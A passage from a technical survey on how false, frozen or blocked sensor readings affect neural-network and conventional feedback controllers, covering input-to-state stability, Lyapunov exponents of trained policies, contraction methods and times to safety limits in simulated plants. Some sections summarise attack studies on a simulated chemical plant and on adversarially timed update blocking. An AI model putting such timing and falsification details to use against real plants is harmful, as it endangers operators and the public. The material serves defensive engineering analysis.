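The pendulum's tendency to fall and regions where the network's output changes sharply with its input could both have contributed to the amplification, but the experiment does not separate their effects. The theoretical part of the paper assumes that the policy has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the results do not include its value. The experiment also covers only one policy on one simulated plant.

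In a further test, a third network, called an observer, was used to correct the readings before they reached the policy. It usually restored nearly full performance against small errors, but failed when the adversary could make large ones. Gupta and Yang point out that the observer did not have to recover the true angle exactly, as long as its estimate led the policy to apply the same force as the true angle would have.

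### What input-to-state stability promises

Control theorists have a standard criterion for loops in which bounded errors have bounded effects. They call it input-to-state stability, or ISS. Sontag (2002), in the lecture *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, presents it as a way to combine two older traditions, one concerned with how a system returns to rest and the other with how it responds to outside signals. With the reading error as the outside signal, the condition is

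|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |δ|).

Here |x(t)| is the plant's distance from rest, and sup |δ| is the largest reading error up to time t. The function β describes the fading effect of the starting state. It increases with the initial displacement and falls to zero as time passes. The function γ is zero when there is no error and grows with the size of the error. For the heated vessel with g = 5, the condition becomes

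|x(n)| ≤ 0.901ⁿ |x(0)| + 0.83 max |δ|.

If the errors are bounded, the plant's state also stays bounded, whatever pattern the errors follow. When the errors stop, the inequality applies again with the state at that moment as the initial state. The γ term is then zero, and the remaining displacement fades within the limit given by β.

Sontag stresses that the theory concerns whether suitable functions β and γ exist, not their exact values. A loop in which a 1 °C error moves the water by 50 °C can therefore still be input-to-state stable. To protect a particular safety margin, an engineer needs numerical values for γ, and also for β, since β allows the temporary growth described above.

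The condition has an equivalent in terms of stored energy. According to a theorem by Sontag and Wang, a system is input-to-state stable exactly when there is an energy-like function V that satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(|δ|),

where α grows with the distance from rest and γ need not be the same function as before. V can increase only while the error supplies more than the loop removes. Far from rest the loop removes more, which keeps the state bounded.

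This version of ISS bounds the state's distance from an equilibrium. In a linear loop, the same bound applies to the state deviation between two moving runs. In a nonlinear loop, that comparison requires a stronger version called incremental ISS.

### Stable loops without this property

For linear loops, stability with perfect readings is enough to guarantee ISS. Nonlinear loops can be stable and still lack it. Sontag gives a mild example:

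x′ = −arctan x + u.

Without an input u, the state returns to zero from any starting point. But the restoring pull never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, so a constant input of u = 2 makes the state grow without bound.

A more violent example comes from Sontag's 2002 lecture:

x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u.

With u = 0, the state decays exponentially. With u = 1 and a start at zero, it reaches infinity after about 2.4 time constants. The threshold for a constant input from that start is 0.5, so the state settles at 0.5 when the input is 0.4 but goes to infinity when the input is 0.6. The state can also grow without limit when the input fades to zero. For example, if it starts at √2 and the input is 1/√(2t + 2), it grows as √(2t + 2).

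This equation can arise from a reasonable design. The plant is x′ = x + (x² + 1)u, and the controller cancels its nonlinear part with u = −2x/(x² + 1). The cancellation is exact only if the actuator delivers the command exactly. Adding −x to the command fixes the problem, because the loop then contains a term −x³ that outweighs any bounded command error. Sontag states a general theorem that if a smooth enough controller stabilises a plant in which the command enters linearly, a modified controller makes the loop input-to-state stable against command errors.

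No equally general repair exists for errors in the readings. In *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems with positive outputs*, Nešić and Sontag (1998) called this one of the most interesting open problems in nonlinear control at the time. They cite Randy Freeman's counterexample, a plant that a continuous controller can stabilise with perfect readings, but that no continuous controller using only the current reading can make input-to-state stable against reading errors.

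Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, write Freeman's plant in coordinates that show the difficulty:

η₁′ = −η₁

η₂′ = (η₁² + η₂²)η₂ + u.

The first coordinate decays on its own. The second, η₂, grows at an increasing rate unless u counteracts it, so the controller needs the sign of η₂. The sensors measure a different pair of numbers, x. To obtain η, the controller has to rotate x through an angle equal to the square of its distance from the origin. At a distance of 100, that angle is 10,000 radians, and an error of 0.016 in the measured distance changes it by half a turn. The controller then gets the sign of η₂ wrong and pushes the plant outward. At greater distances, a smaller error has the same effect.

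The counterexample therefore depends on starting far enough away. Sanfelice and Teel note that if the plant and the stabilising controller are both continuous, then for any bounded set of starting states, small enough reading errors leave the states bounded. This weaker guarantee does not include a specific limit on the errors, and the tolerable error may shrink as the set grows.

Memory prolonged the effect of a false reading in the vessel, but it helps with Freeman's plant. Sanfelice and Teel design a controller that stores the measured size of the state whenever it reverses its push, and reverses again if the measured size later doubles. They prove that this gives ISS against reading errors, apart from a residual that the designer can make as small as desired. Nešić and Sontag use memory in a related problem, a linear plant whose sensor shows the size of a quantity but not its sign. Their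 controller observes the plant, pushes it into a region where the sign is certain, reconstructs the state and then drives it towards rest. The remaining deviation is at most proportional to the largest reading error.

If a loop is input-to-state stable against command errors and its policy is memoryless with a finite Lipschitz constant L, the loop is also input-to-state stable against reading errors, because a reading error ε acts like a command error of at most Lε. This argument does not apply to Freeman's plant. Commands strong enough to hold that plant must grow roughly with the cube of the distance, so no single L covers all states. Standard neural networks do have a finite L, although it may be far too large to give a useful bound.

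### The small-gain test

The small-gain test can provide an actual number. Let G be the largest factor by which the plant, without its controller, turns a command error into a state deviation. The policy has slope L and receives both the deviation and the reading error, so

|e| ≤ G L (|e| + |δ|).

If G L is below 1, this rearranges to

|e| ≤ [G L / (1 − G L)] |δ|.

The test is attractive for neural networks because it requires only one number from the policy. In the previous section's units, the heated vessel has G = 1, since a command of one unit eventually warms the water by one degree. With g = 5, the product Gg is 5 and the vessel fails the test, even though the loop is stable and its true bound is 0.83 |δ|.

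The test fails because it does not account for the direction of the command. A policy that heated the water more when it was already too warm could have the same slope of 5, and that loop would run away. The bound is loose even when the vessel passes. At g = 0.5 it allows a deviation equal to the reading error, three times the true maximum. A policy that pushed the wrong way with a slope of 0.5 would reach the bound exactly. Passing also limits performance, because with g below 1 the controller leaves more than half of any lasting disturbance uncorrected. For accumulating and runaway plants, G is infinite, so the test in this form never succeeds.

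Engineers can make the test less cautious by splitting the policy into a known linear part and a remainder. Suppose they know the vessel's policy has a slope close to 5, in the correct direction. With this linear part included in the plant, one unit of additional command changes the water temperature by only one sixth of a degree. The test then accepts any remainder with a slope below 6. If the remainder's slope is at most 1, the deviation is guaranteed to be at most 1.2 times the reading error. This bound is still higher than the true value, but it is small enough to compare with the 3 °C margin.

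*Neural-ESO* (2026) uses a similar division for robots. A conventional controller with position and speed feedback makes the robot follow its path, while a neural network helps estimate disturbances that the controller then cancels. The tracking error is input-to-state stable with respect to the error in the estimated disturbance, so the result does not directly bound the effect of a false position reading. The proof also requires a small-gain condition that depends on the trained network's Lipschitz property.

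Other proofs for neural controllers also assume errors elsewhere in the loop. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) proves that bounded disturbances to the plant lead to bounded states and commands while the neural controller is being updated, and gives an ISS-type bound under additional conditions. *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports a stability proof for a learned policy, with simulations of a satellite and a robot arm. In its model, the policy receives the true state, and false data corrupts its commands after it issues them.

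For a memoryless policy, bounding the deviation caused by a command error of Lε could connect some of these results to false readings. If the controller has memory, a false reading also changes its internal state, so bounding the immediate command error is not enough.

A direct check of the complete loop can be less conservative than the small-gain test, but it is hard to compute. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) cites the result that deciding whether a loop returns to rest is in general NP-hard, even when the network has a single neuron. This means that no known method solves every such problem efficiently as the problems grow. The paper's method searches for an energy-like function, built from squared polynomials, that would prove the loop stable. If the search fails, the loop may still be stable, as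 the vessel is when it fails the small-gain test.

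## Do trained policies bring disturbed trajectories back together?

Stability is hard to prove for neural-network controllers, but engineers can test it more directly in simulation. They can start two copies of a plant in almost the same state, run both under the same policy with correct readings, and watch whether their states converge or diverge. Researchers have done this mainly with simulated robots. Almost all the controllers below are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The figures for the heated vessel again assume the proportional policy with g = 5.

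### Lyapunov exponents

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, is the average exponential rate at which the two copies separate:

λ₁ = lim (1/t) ln( |s(t) − ŝ(t)| / |s(0) − ŝ(0)| ).

Here s and ŝ are the states of the two copies, and in the limit the starting gap goes to zero and the time t goes to infinity. Nearby trajectories separate if the exponent is positive and converge if it is negative. In a linear loop with one variable, the exponent is the logarithm of the forgetting factor. For the vessel this is ln 0.901, or −0.104 per reading. With a fixed command, the exponent is 0 for the accumulating plant and 0.017 for the runaway plant.

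A system with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents. The dynamics stretch and squeeze a tiny ball of starting states around the true one into an ellipsoid. Each exponent is the growth rate of one axis, and their sum is the growth rate of the volume. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a system stable if λ₁, the largest exponent, is negative; unstable if λ₁ and the sum are both positive; and chaotic if λ₁ is positive but the sum is negative. Nearby trajectories in a chaotic system separate exponentially at first but stay within a limited region.

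A negative sum of Lyapunov exponents does not by itself keep trajectories bounded. If one variable grows by 10% per step and another halves, the sum is negative, but the first variable still grows without bound. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) also note in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that an unstable equilibrium can have a positive exponent without chaos. Calling a loop chaotic therefore requires separate evidence that its trajectories stay bounded.

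To estimate all the exponents, a program tracks one small perturbation vector for each state variable. Without correction, the vectors would soon point in nearly the same direction, because the fastest-growing component outgrows the rest. *SuPLE* (2024), which uses exponents measured over a limited time as a training reward for robots, describes this problem and the standard remedy. Every few steps, the program keeps the direction of the first vector and removes from each later vector the parts that lie along the earlier ones, so that all the vectors are at right angles. It then records how much each vector has grown and resets its length. Averaging the logarithm of each vector's growth per step gives the exponents. Without the resets, the perturbations would eventually become as large as the region the trajectories occupy and stop growing, which would make the estimate too low.

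### Seven simulated tasks

Young and Pugeault applied this method to seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. Three tasks have four state variables each: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four have 18 each: making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a "cheetah" run.

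The researchers trained policies for each task with three methods, using three random seeds per method. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn directly from recorded experience. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. For comparison, the researchers also tested a controller that issued no commands. They tracked perturbation vectors of length 10⁻⁴ for 1,000 steps from each of 20 starting states, making the vectors orthogonal again every ten steps. The simulations were deterministic, so randomness could not have caused the trajectories to separate.

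SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents on the three simple tasks. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these tasks. Its pole stayed up but kept moving within a high-reward region. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three methods produced a positive largest exponent, but the sum of the exponents was negative. In one example under SAC, changing the initial angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different runs after about 50 steps.

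The passive controller's exponent was zero, and Young and Pugeault conclude that the trained policies directly influence stability. They also describe the uncontrolled systems as naturally invariant to small perturbations, but a zero exponent doesn't establish that. A point mass with a slight error in its speed drifts steadily away from its original path, yet its exponent is zero because the drift is slower than exponential.

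Dreamer V3's walking policy had a Lyapunov exponent λ₁ of 0.161 per step. At that rate, the gap between two trajectories doubles every 4.3 steps and grows from 10⁻⁴ to 1 in about 57 steps. Making the initial gap ten times smaller delays this by only 14 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats the Lyapunov time, 1/λ₁, as the approximate horizon beyond which predictions of the state lose their meaning, which is about six steps for this policy.

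### Penalising divergence during training

Young and Pugeault then changed Dreamer V3's training to discourage divergence. At each update, the learned model generates three plausible futures from the same state. The training program measures how much the predicted states and the model's internal states vary across the three futures, and adds that variance to the quantity the policy has to minimise. The rounded results, averaged over three seeds, were as follows:

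| Task | λ₁, standard | λ₁, with penalty | Reward, standard | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

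The exponent became negative only for the point mass, and it rose for the cart-pole swing-up. The cheetah's reward fell by 8%. The walking policy improved slightly, with a gap between trajectories now doubling every 4.9 steps instead of every 4.3.

In a second experiment, closer to the problem of false readings, Young and Pugeault added random noise to every observation in six of the tasks, with standard deviations of up to 1. The penalty clearly improved the reward in four tasks and made little difference for the standing walker and the cheetah. These gains did not match the changes in the exponents. The standing walker's exponent fell the most, but its reward did not clearly improve, while the swing-up task's reward improved even though its exponent had risen. The penalty did make the standing walker's movements more consistent under noise.

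### When the return becomes a fractal

Divergence also affects training. Suppose two policies differ by a small amount ε in their weights. Their trajectories separate roughly as ε e^(λt), while the training program discounts the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The difference between their returns is then about

ε (1 + γe^λ + (γe^λ)² + …).

If λ is below −ln γ, this sum is finite and the return changes in proportion to ε. For the common choice γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01 per step.

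Above the threshold, the terms keep growing until the trajectories are as far apart as the region allows, which takes about ln(1/ε)/λ steps. After that, the two policies may earn completely different rewards, but discounting has shrunk those rewards by a factor of about ε^α, where α = −ln γ / λ. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference in return is at most proportional to ε^α. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.161, α is only 0.06, so making the change in the weights a thousand times smaller reduces the bound by only about a third. If the return actually varies this sharply, it has no slope for the training program to follow, and its graph can be a fractal, with new jumps at every magnification.

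The bound describes the worst case. If every state earned the same reward, the graph of the return would be flat however chaotic the plant. The theorem also covers infinitely long runs. Over a finite run with smooth physics and a smooth policy, the return has a slope everywhere, although that slope can be far too steep to be useful.

Wang and colleagues tested randomly initialised networks and found a smooth graph for a single pendulum. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated α at 0.43 with γ = 0.9. For a simulated hopping robot, the graph was nearly straight at γ = 0.8 and jagged at γ = 0.99. Young and Pugeault found a similar effect in a trained SAC walker, whose total reward varied widely with the size of a small initial displacement.

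Training can still succeed under these conditions. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains that many methods try random variations of each command, which averages out the jumps. The averaging can also hide the best policy if it sits on a narrow spike. Even slight retraining may change how a chaotic loop behaves, so plant engineers' old test results may no longer apply.

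### From walking robots to process plants

Young and Pugeault displaced the true state directly. The exponent describes what happens after such a displacement, but it doesn't measure how far a false reading displaces the state. Two loops with the same exponent can therefore react very differently to the same sensor error.

They also displaced the state only once in this experiment. When false readings continue, the effects of older ones fade in the vessel, but in a loop with an exponent of 0.161, a deviation grows about 25-fold in 20 steps. The linear formula gives no upper limit on the deviation for such a loop, so only the actuators or nonlinear behaviour far from the original trajectory can limit it.

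An exponent also describes only small displacements. The runaway plant with the weak actuator has an exponent of −0.07 per reading near its setpoint, so small deviations fade, but it cannot recover from deviations beyond 2 °C. Even for small deviations, the exponent is only a long-run average rate of growth or decay. The two-variable loop in the previous section has an exponent of −0.105 per step, yet a deviation in it almost doubles before it fades.

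A positive exponent does not necessarily mean danger. Dreamer V3's balancing policy earned 979 out of 1,000 points even though its trajectories diverged. If a vessel's temperature wandered chaotically within half a degree of 60 °C, nobody could predict its exact value an hour ahead, but it would stay well inside the 3 °C margin. The exponent doesn't measure what an engineer needs to know, which is how wide a region the trajectories stay within and where the safety limits lie.

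Walking also differs from most process control because a walker has no resting point to return to. If a push moves it slightly ahead in its stride or along the track, a policy that only has to keep it moving need not correct the shift. Even an excellent walking policy would therefore have a largest exponent close to zero rather than clearly negative. The exponents of 0.13 to 0.17 that Dreamer V3 produced on the walker should be judged against zero, but they are still much too high for this effect to explain.

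Process control usually has a definite target. For example, *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (2024) trains policies to bring a simulated three-vessel chemical process to a chosen steady state. This resembles the point-mass task, where SAC and TD3 brought trajectories back together, so the positive exponents for walking are weak evidence about how a temperature loop would behave.

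Whether disturbed trajectories converge depends as much on the reward as on the type of plant. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, argue that trajectories converge only when the reward constrains every dimension of the state. A reward based only on product quality and energy use could let a tank level drift, even in a plant with a good steady state.

### Fine-tuning after training

*GIFT* tests this idea on policies that have already learned their task. The program runs a trained policy from 128 starting states and keeps the run with the highest reward as a reference. It then continues the training with a new reward, which depends only on how closely each observation follows the reference:

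reward = 1 / (1 + (κd)²).

Here d is the distance between the new observation and the next point on the reference run, and κ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The distance includes every observed variable, even those that the original reward ignored.

Young and Pugeault fine-tuned policies trained with SAC or PPO on three walker tasks and three simulated humanoid tasks. For SAC, fine-tuning reduced the exponent by a factor of 8 to 56. On the humanoid's walking task, it fell from 0.192 to 0.003, which lengthens the doubling time from under 4 steps to about 200, and the reward rose from 920 to 940 because the robot fell over less often. On the walker's running task, the reward dropped by about 3%. All the exponents remained slightly positive, as expected for movements without a resting point.

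The paper also reports a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO, but the largest PPO reduction in its table is about threefold. On the walker's walking task, the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053 and the average reward fell by 6%, though with wide error margins. A low exponent does not prove good control. Before fine-tuning, PPO's standing policy for the humanoid had an exponent of only 0.012 but earned 84 points out of 1,000, presumably because the robot barely stood.

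### Policies trained to contract

Contraction is a stronger requirement than a negative exponent. A closed loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories under the same inputs converge exponentially at a guaranteed rate. The usual proof measures the gap δx between neighbouring trajectories with a matrix M(x), called a contraction metric, which weights the variables differently in different states. The weighted gap V = δxᵀ M(x) δx has to shrink at every moment, so that

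dV/dt ≤ −2cV

for some rate c > 0. If the eigenvalues of M stay between m_min and m_max, the ordinary gap then satisfies

|δx(t)| ≤ √(m_max / m_min) |δx(0)| e^(−ct).

The square root limits how much a gap can grow temporarily, which the exponent alone does not show. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) sets the two eigenvalue bounds to 0.1 and 10 in its experiments. Even a perfect certificate with these values would allow a gap to grow tenfold before it shrank. A displacement of 0.5 °C could then reach 5 °C, so with a margin of 3 °C the certificate would not rule out crossing the limit.

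Their method trains one network to produce M and another to control the robot, with a reward that increases as the weighted distance from the desired path shrinks. In simulation, this reduced the accumulated tracking error of a small vertical-take-off aircraft by 41% compared with PPO. For a quadrotor, the average improvement was 5%, well within the uncertainty. None of the four simulated robots tracked its path worse on average than under PPO.

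The paper proves that an exactly optimal policy eventually brings the robot back to its path. The theorem guarantees exponential convergence only when the discount factor γ is low, because a policy that plans far ahead may accept a larger error now for a smaller total later. At the paper's target convergence rate of 0.5 per second and the wheeled robot's ten commands per second, γ must be below about 0.11, but training used 0.99. The trained policy might still converge exponentially, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

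Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, add a penalty to PPO whenever the weighted gap shrinks too slowly. They trained a four-legged robot to hold a handstand on a moving platform while staying within 0.8 m of its starting point. Over 2,500 runs, the paper's table reports failure rates of 0% for the new method and 99% for plain PPO, but its text reports 10% and 89%. In a separate test, a real robot held the handstand in wind of up to 9.6 m/s, though the wind pushed the robot without making its sensor readings false.

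Zinage and colleagues acknowledge that demanding faster contraction makes the policy harder to train. Their guarantee covers only the region of states explored in training. The proof also appears to contain an error. The sign of the convergence rate flips partway through, so the final condition becomes easier to meet as the claimed rate increases. The experimental results don't depend on the proof, but they should not be considered certified.

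*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) is the contraction study closest to industrial equipment. It trains a policy on a real hydraulic actuator alongside a conventional controller and uses the contraction condition as a monitor. When the loop is about to lose stability, the monitor makes the smallest correction to the command that keeps the loop stable.

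### Networks built to be stable

Another approach restricts the network's structure so that every choice of weights satisfies the condition. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses recurrent equilibrium networks. Their internal memory is contracting, so an old false reading fades from it, and their Lipschitz constant has a chosen upper limit. These properties do not guarantee that the complete loop is stable, because even a memoryless policy with a modest slope can destabilise a plant with a delay.

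*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to the closed loop. Its design, based on a classical scheme, keeps a stabilising controller in place and adds a network that responds to the difference between predicted and actual measurements. The network therefore also reacts to false readings, but its structure limits the reaction. The design also works with "economic" rewards that have no stabilising effect, such as a reward for cheap operation. The guarantee fails under certain combinations of conditions, where an outside disturbance can stop trajectories from converging.

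These networks take longer to compute because they solve an equation at every time step. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) remove this equation and report training and operation up to ten times faster, with similar performance.

*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) includes measurement errors. Its network imitates a conventional controller that optimises predicted behaviour and estimates the plant's state from noisy readings. From all 100 starting states tested, the network brought the plant close to its target, though not exactly to it. The energy-like function that measures distance from rest could rise at individual steps, so the proof uses a second function that fell steadily during the approach. The test covered random measurement noise but not a lasting bias.

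## How long must readings be false or missing before a plant reaches its limits?

When a reading freezes, a policy without memory repeats its last command, and the plant runs without feedback. How long it stays within its limits then depends on its physics, the repeated command, and any disturbances.

### A plant left with its last command

Suppose the reading freezes while the heated vessel, the accumulating plant and the runaway plant are each at rest at their setpoints, 3 °C below the safety limit. At the same moment a steady disturbance begins. We measure it by how far it would eventually warm the vessel at fixed heater power, so feed water that arrives 6 °C warmer is a disturbance of 6 °C. In all three plants, a disturbance of that size starts a temperature rise of 0.01 °C per second. The calculated times to limit are:

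| Disturbance | Heated vessel | Accumulating plant | Runaway plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 7 min | 5 min | 4 min |
| 1 °C | never (settles 1 °C too warm) | 30 min | 14 min |
| 0.1 °C | never (settles 0.1 °C too warm) | 5 h | 34 min |

With correct readings, the proportional policy with g = 5 would keep all three plants within 1.5 °C of the setpoint, even under the largest disturbance. Without them, a large disturbance drives every plant to its limits within minutes. The type of plant affects this time mainly when the disturbance is small. Reducing the disturbance from 1 °C to 0.1 °C makes the accumulating plant take ten times as long to reach its limits, but the runaway plant only two and a half times as long, because the runaway plant's displacement grows exponentially.

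A controller with memory may keep changing its command after the reading freezes. If a policy uses the last six readings, its command stops changing after a minute, because its input does. An integral term keeps adding to the command as long as the frozen reading differs from the setpoint. Suppose the vessel's thermometer freezes at 59.9 °C, 0.1 °C below the setpoint, and nothing disturbs the vessel. The proportional policy adds 2 kW, and the water settles half a degree too warm. The integrating controller from the resonance example adds another kilowatt every minute, and the water reaches 63 °C after about 21 minutes.

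### Hours to shutdown in a simulated chemical plant

Krotofil and Cárdenas tested false and frozen readings on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that makes two liquid products from four gases in reactions that give off heat. A cooled reactor feeds a condenser and a separator, a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor, and a stripping column purifies the product. Eighteen conventional proportional-integral (PI) controllers ran the plant. Each run simulated up to 72 hours, with a new reading every 36 seconds, while the composition of one feed varied at random.

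For each of 16 sensors, the researchers recorded the lowest and highest values that occurred with true readings. They then held the reading permanently at one of these two values, which gave 32 tests with fairly mild errors. The plant shut itself down in 24 of them, after anywhere from 20 minutes to more than 8 hours. Half of these shutdowns took more than 3 hours. In the other eight tests, the plant never reached a shutdown limit.

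How soon the plant hit a limit depended on how the error reached the limiting variable. Reactor pressure took from about 20 minutes to 8 hours to reach its limit, depending on which reading was false. Krotofil and Cárdenas point out that the reaction rate rises exponentially with temperature, so a slight warming raises the pressure disproportionately, and the gas vent valve is too small to counter a rapid rise. One false reading set the whole plant oscillating until the liquid level in the separator hit its lower limit after about seven hours. Another made the level fall at a constant rate, as in an accumulating plant, and it reached the same limit in half the time.

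Larger errors did not always shorten the time to shutdown. The researchers repeated the test on the three most resilient loops with false readings at the ends of the sensor's full range. One loop showed no effect and another only a slight one, but in the third the plant shut down after 8 minutes instead of about seven hours. A time measured with one size of error therefore does not reliably predict the time with another, even in the same loop.

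A falsely low reading of the reactor pressure took 8 hours to cause a shutdown. Because the false value stayed below the setpoint, the integral term kept pushing the pressure up. When the researchers repeatedly falsified the reading for 2 hours and then supplied true readings for 8 hours, the pressure returned to normal within 3 hours each time. With only one hour of true readings between the false periods, the pressure still did not reach its limit, and its average fell, which the paper does not explain. Krotofil and Cárdenas note that neither schedule was the most harmful possible, so the tests do not show that the plant can withstand every pattern of intermittent false readings.

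They also froze the pressure reading for 10 hours. Depending on when the freeze began, which was chosen at random, the effect ranged from negligible to a shutdown. They describe the chance of reaching an unsafe state as "rather low" for freezes under 10 hours and "rather high" above 15 hours, but give no percentages. One plausible reason for the variation is the integral term, since the frozen value could be slightly above or below the setpoint, which would determine the direction in which the controller kept pushing.

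These times also reflect a comfortable margin, since the simulated reactor normally ran near 2,800 kPa, about 200 kPa below its shutdown pressure. The cheapest operating point is much closer to the shutdown pressure, and Krotofil and Cárdenas cite an estimate that keeping a 100 kPa margin adds 5% to the operating cost. A plant that runs closer to the limit to save money has less time to respond to a false reading. Even with correct readings, losing one feed shuts down the simulated plant in less than 8 hours.

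### A lower bound on blocked updates

For fast plants, it is useful to count how many control updates can go missing before the plant reaches its limits. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on that number. In the paper's model, interference blocks new commands from reaching the actuator, which holds the last command it received. A frozen reading has the same effect if the policy has no memory.

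The derivation uses an energy-like function V(x) = xᵀPx, which is zero at rest and grows with the square of the distance from it. V₀ is its value when the blocking starts. V_crit is the lowest value of V on the edge of the safe region, so the plant is certainly safe while V stays below V_crit. Near rest, a plant with a fixed command moves according to x(k+1) = Φx(k), where Φ is a matrix. Let G₁ be the largest factor by which one such step can multiply the distance √V. One blocked update then multiplies V by at most G₁², and N blocked updates multiply it by at most G₁²ᴺ.

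The proof assumes that updates which do arrive never increase V. The plant can therefore leave the safe region only if V₀G₁²ᴺ is at least V_crit. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ log(V_crit/V₀) / (2 log G₁).

For a simulated pendulum, G₁ is 1.22 and log(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29. The formula gives 3.29 / (2 × 0.199) = 8.3, so at least 9 updates must go missing before the pendulum reaches its limit. With an update every 0.05 s, that takes 0.45 s. Halving the starting displacement would add only three or four updates, because the displacement grows exponentially.

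Haroon and colleagues compared the bound with simulations in which they blocked a single run of consecutive updates from the start. They recorded the smallest number that crashed the plant in at least 95 of 100 runs:

| Plant | Calculated bound | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9 updates (0.45 s) | 30 updates (1.5 s) |
| Pole on a cart | 3 updates (0.12 s) | 30 updates (1.2 s) |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 5 updates (0.2 s) | more than 80 updates (more than 3.2 s) |

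These thresholds apply to a conventional linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Engineers compute an LQR from the plant's linearised equations to keep a weighted sum of squared deviations and commands small. The quadrotor test stopped at 80 blocked updates, when 91% of the runs had crashed.

No run can crash sooner than the bound, but a typical run can last longer. The bound assumes that a displacement grows in the most dangerous direction at every step, while a real one usually points in another direction at first. The measured threshold differs from the bound because it requires nearly all runs to crash.

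Even as a floor, the bound depends on simplifications. It describes the linearised plant, while the simulations used the full nonlinear equations. Haroon and colleagues also calculated V₀ as an average over 100 starting states, so a run that starts further from rest has a lower floor. Most importantly, they assume that the held command is the one that keeps the plant at rest. They acknowledge that any other command adds a further push, and rely on the gap between the calculated and measured numbers to cover it.

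That push can be large. Suppose the invented runaway plant is half a degree too cold when its updates stop, with g = 5. According to the bound, the plant can't be 3 °C from its setpoint until 108 updates are missing. But the actuator keeps applying the correction for the cold, so the plant warms past the setpoint and reaches the upper limit after 61 updates, or ten minutes. The simplification also leaves out disturbances. For the heated vessel, G₁ is below 1, so the theorem implies that no number of missing updates can cause a crash, although warm feed water brings the vessel to its limit in seven minutes.

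### One long interruption or several short ones

According to the same proof, one unbroken interruption is the worst case for a given number of blocked updates. Each blocked update multiplies the bound on V by G₁², regardless of order, and any period of working control between blocked updates lowers the bound by multiplying it by a factor below 1.

Nine consecutive blocked updates can multiply the pendulum's V by up to 36, and leaving the safe region takes a factor of 27. If the same nine blocked updates come in four groups, and the controller reduces V by 20% in each of the three gaps, V can grow by a factor of at most 18, so the pendulum cannot leave the safe region. The chemical plant's recovery after two hours of false pressure readings fits this pattern, although the theorem doesn't cover that case.

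The result concerns the certified bound, and the real plant may behave differently. When a trained adversary chose when to block updates to a quadrotor under LQR control, it caused a crash in every run, blocking an average of 19 updates per run over an average of 1.8 separate periods. Blocking 80 updates in a row did not always cause a crash. The quadrotor can fail by tilting too far or by drifting too far sideways or vertically, and a short period of control between blocks can leave it moving in a more dangerous direction even while V falls.

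### Learned controllers that lose their updates

Haroon and colleagues also tested three learned controllers on each plant. These neural networks output a command and a waiting time of up to eight steps before the next update. Their training rewarded long waits, which save communication. If a supervisor predicts that the plant will leave its safe region, it replaces the network's command with the LQR command.

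The researchers did not measure a duration threshold for these controllers. They reported the average blocked time before a crash when the trained adversary chose the timing:

| Plant | Conventional LQR | Three learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.14 s | 1.06, 1.12 and 1.13 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.88 s | 0.55, 0.32 and 0.40 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.76 s | 1.07, 1.24 and 0.65 s |

On the pendulum, the type of controller made almost no difference. The learned policies normally updated every 0.28 to 0.40 s and the LQR controller every 0.05 s, but once updates stop, only the held command and gravity act on the pendulum. On the cart, the learned controllers withstood less blocking than LQR. The result for the middle one is weak evidence, because that controller dropped the pole in 31% of runs with no interference. For the quadrotor, the results behind the two highest averages varied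 too widely between training runs of the adversary to show an advantage over LQR.

The difference was clearer with short, regular interruptions. When updates were blocked for four steps (0.16 to 0.2 s) at a time, with a single update between blocks, the LQR controller failed in 3% of the pendulum runs and none of the cart runs, while all six learned controllers for these two plants failed in every run. A likely reason is that a controller that already waits several steps between updates has used up part of the plant's tolerance before an interruption begins. Average waiting time explains only part of the difference. Haroon and colleagues found that controllers with similar average waits differed in how exposed they were, which they attribute to the structure of the individual policies.

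### How much interruption a stable loop can tolerate

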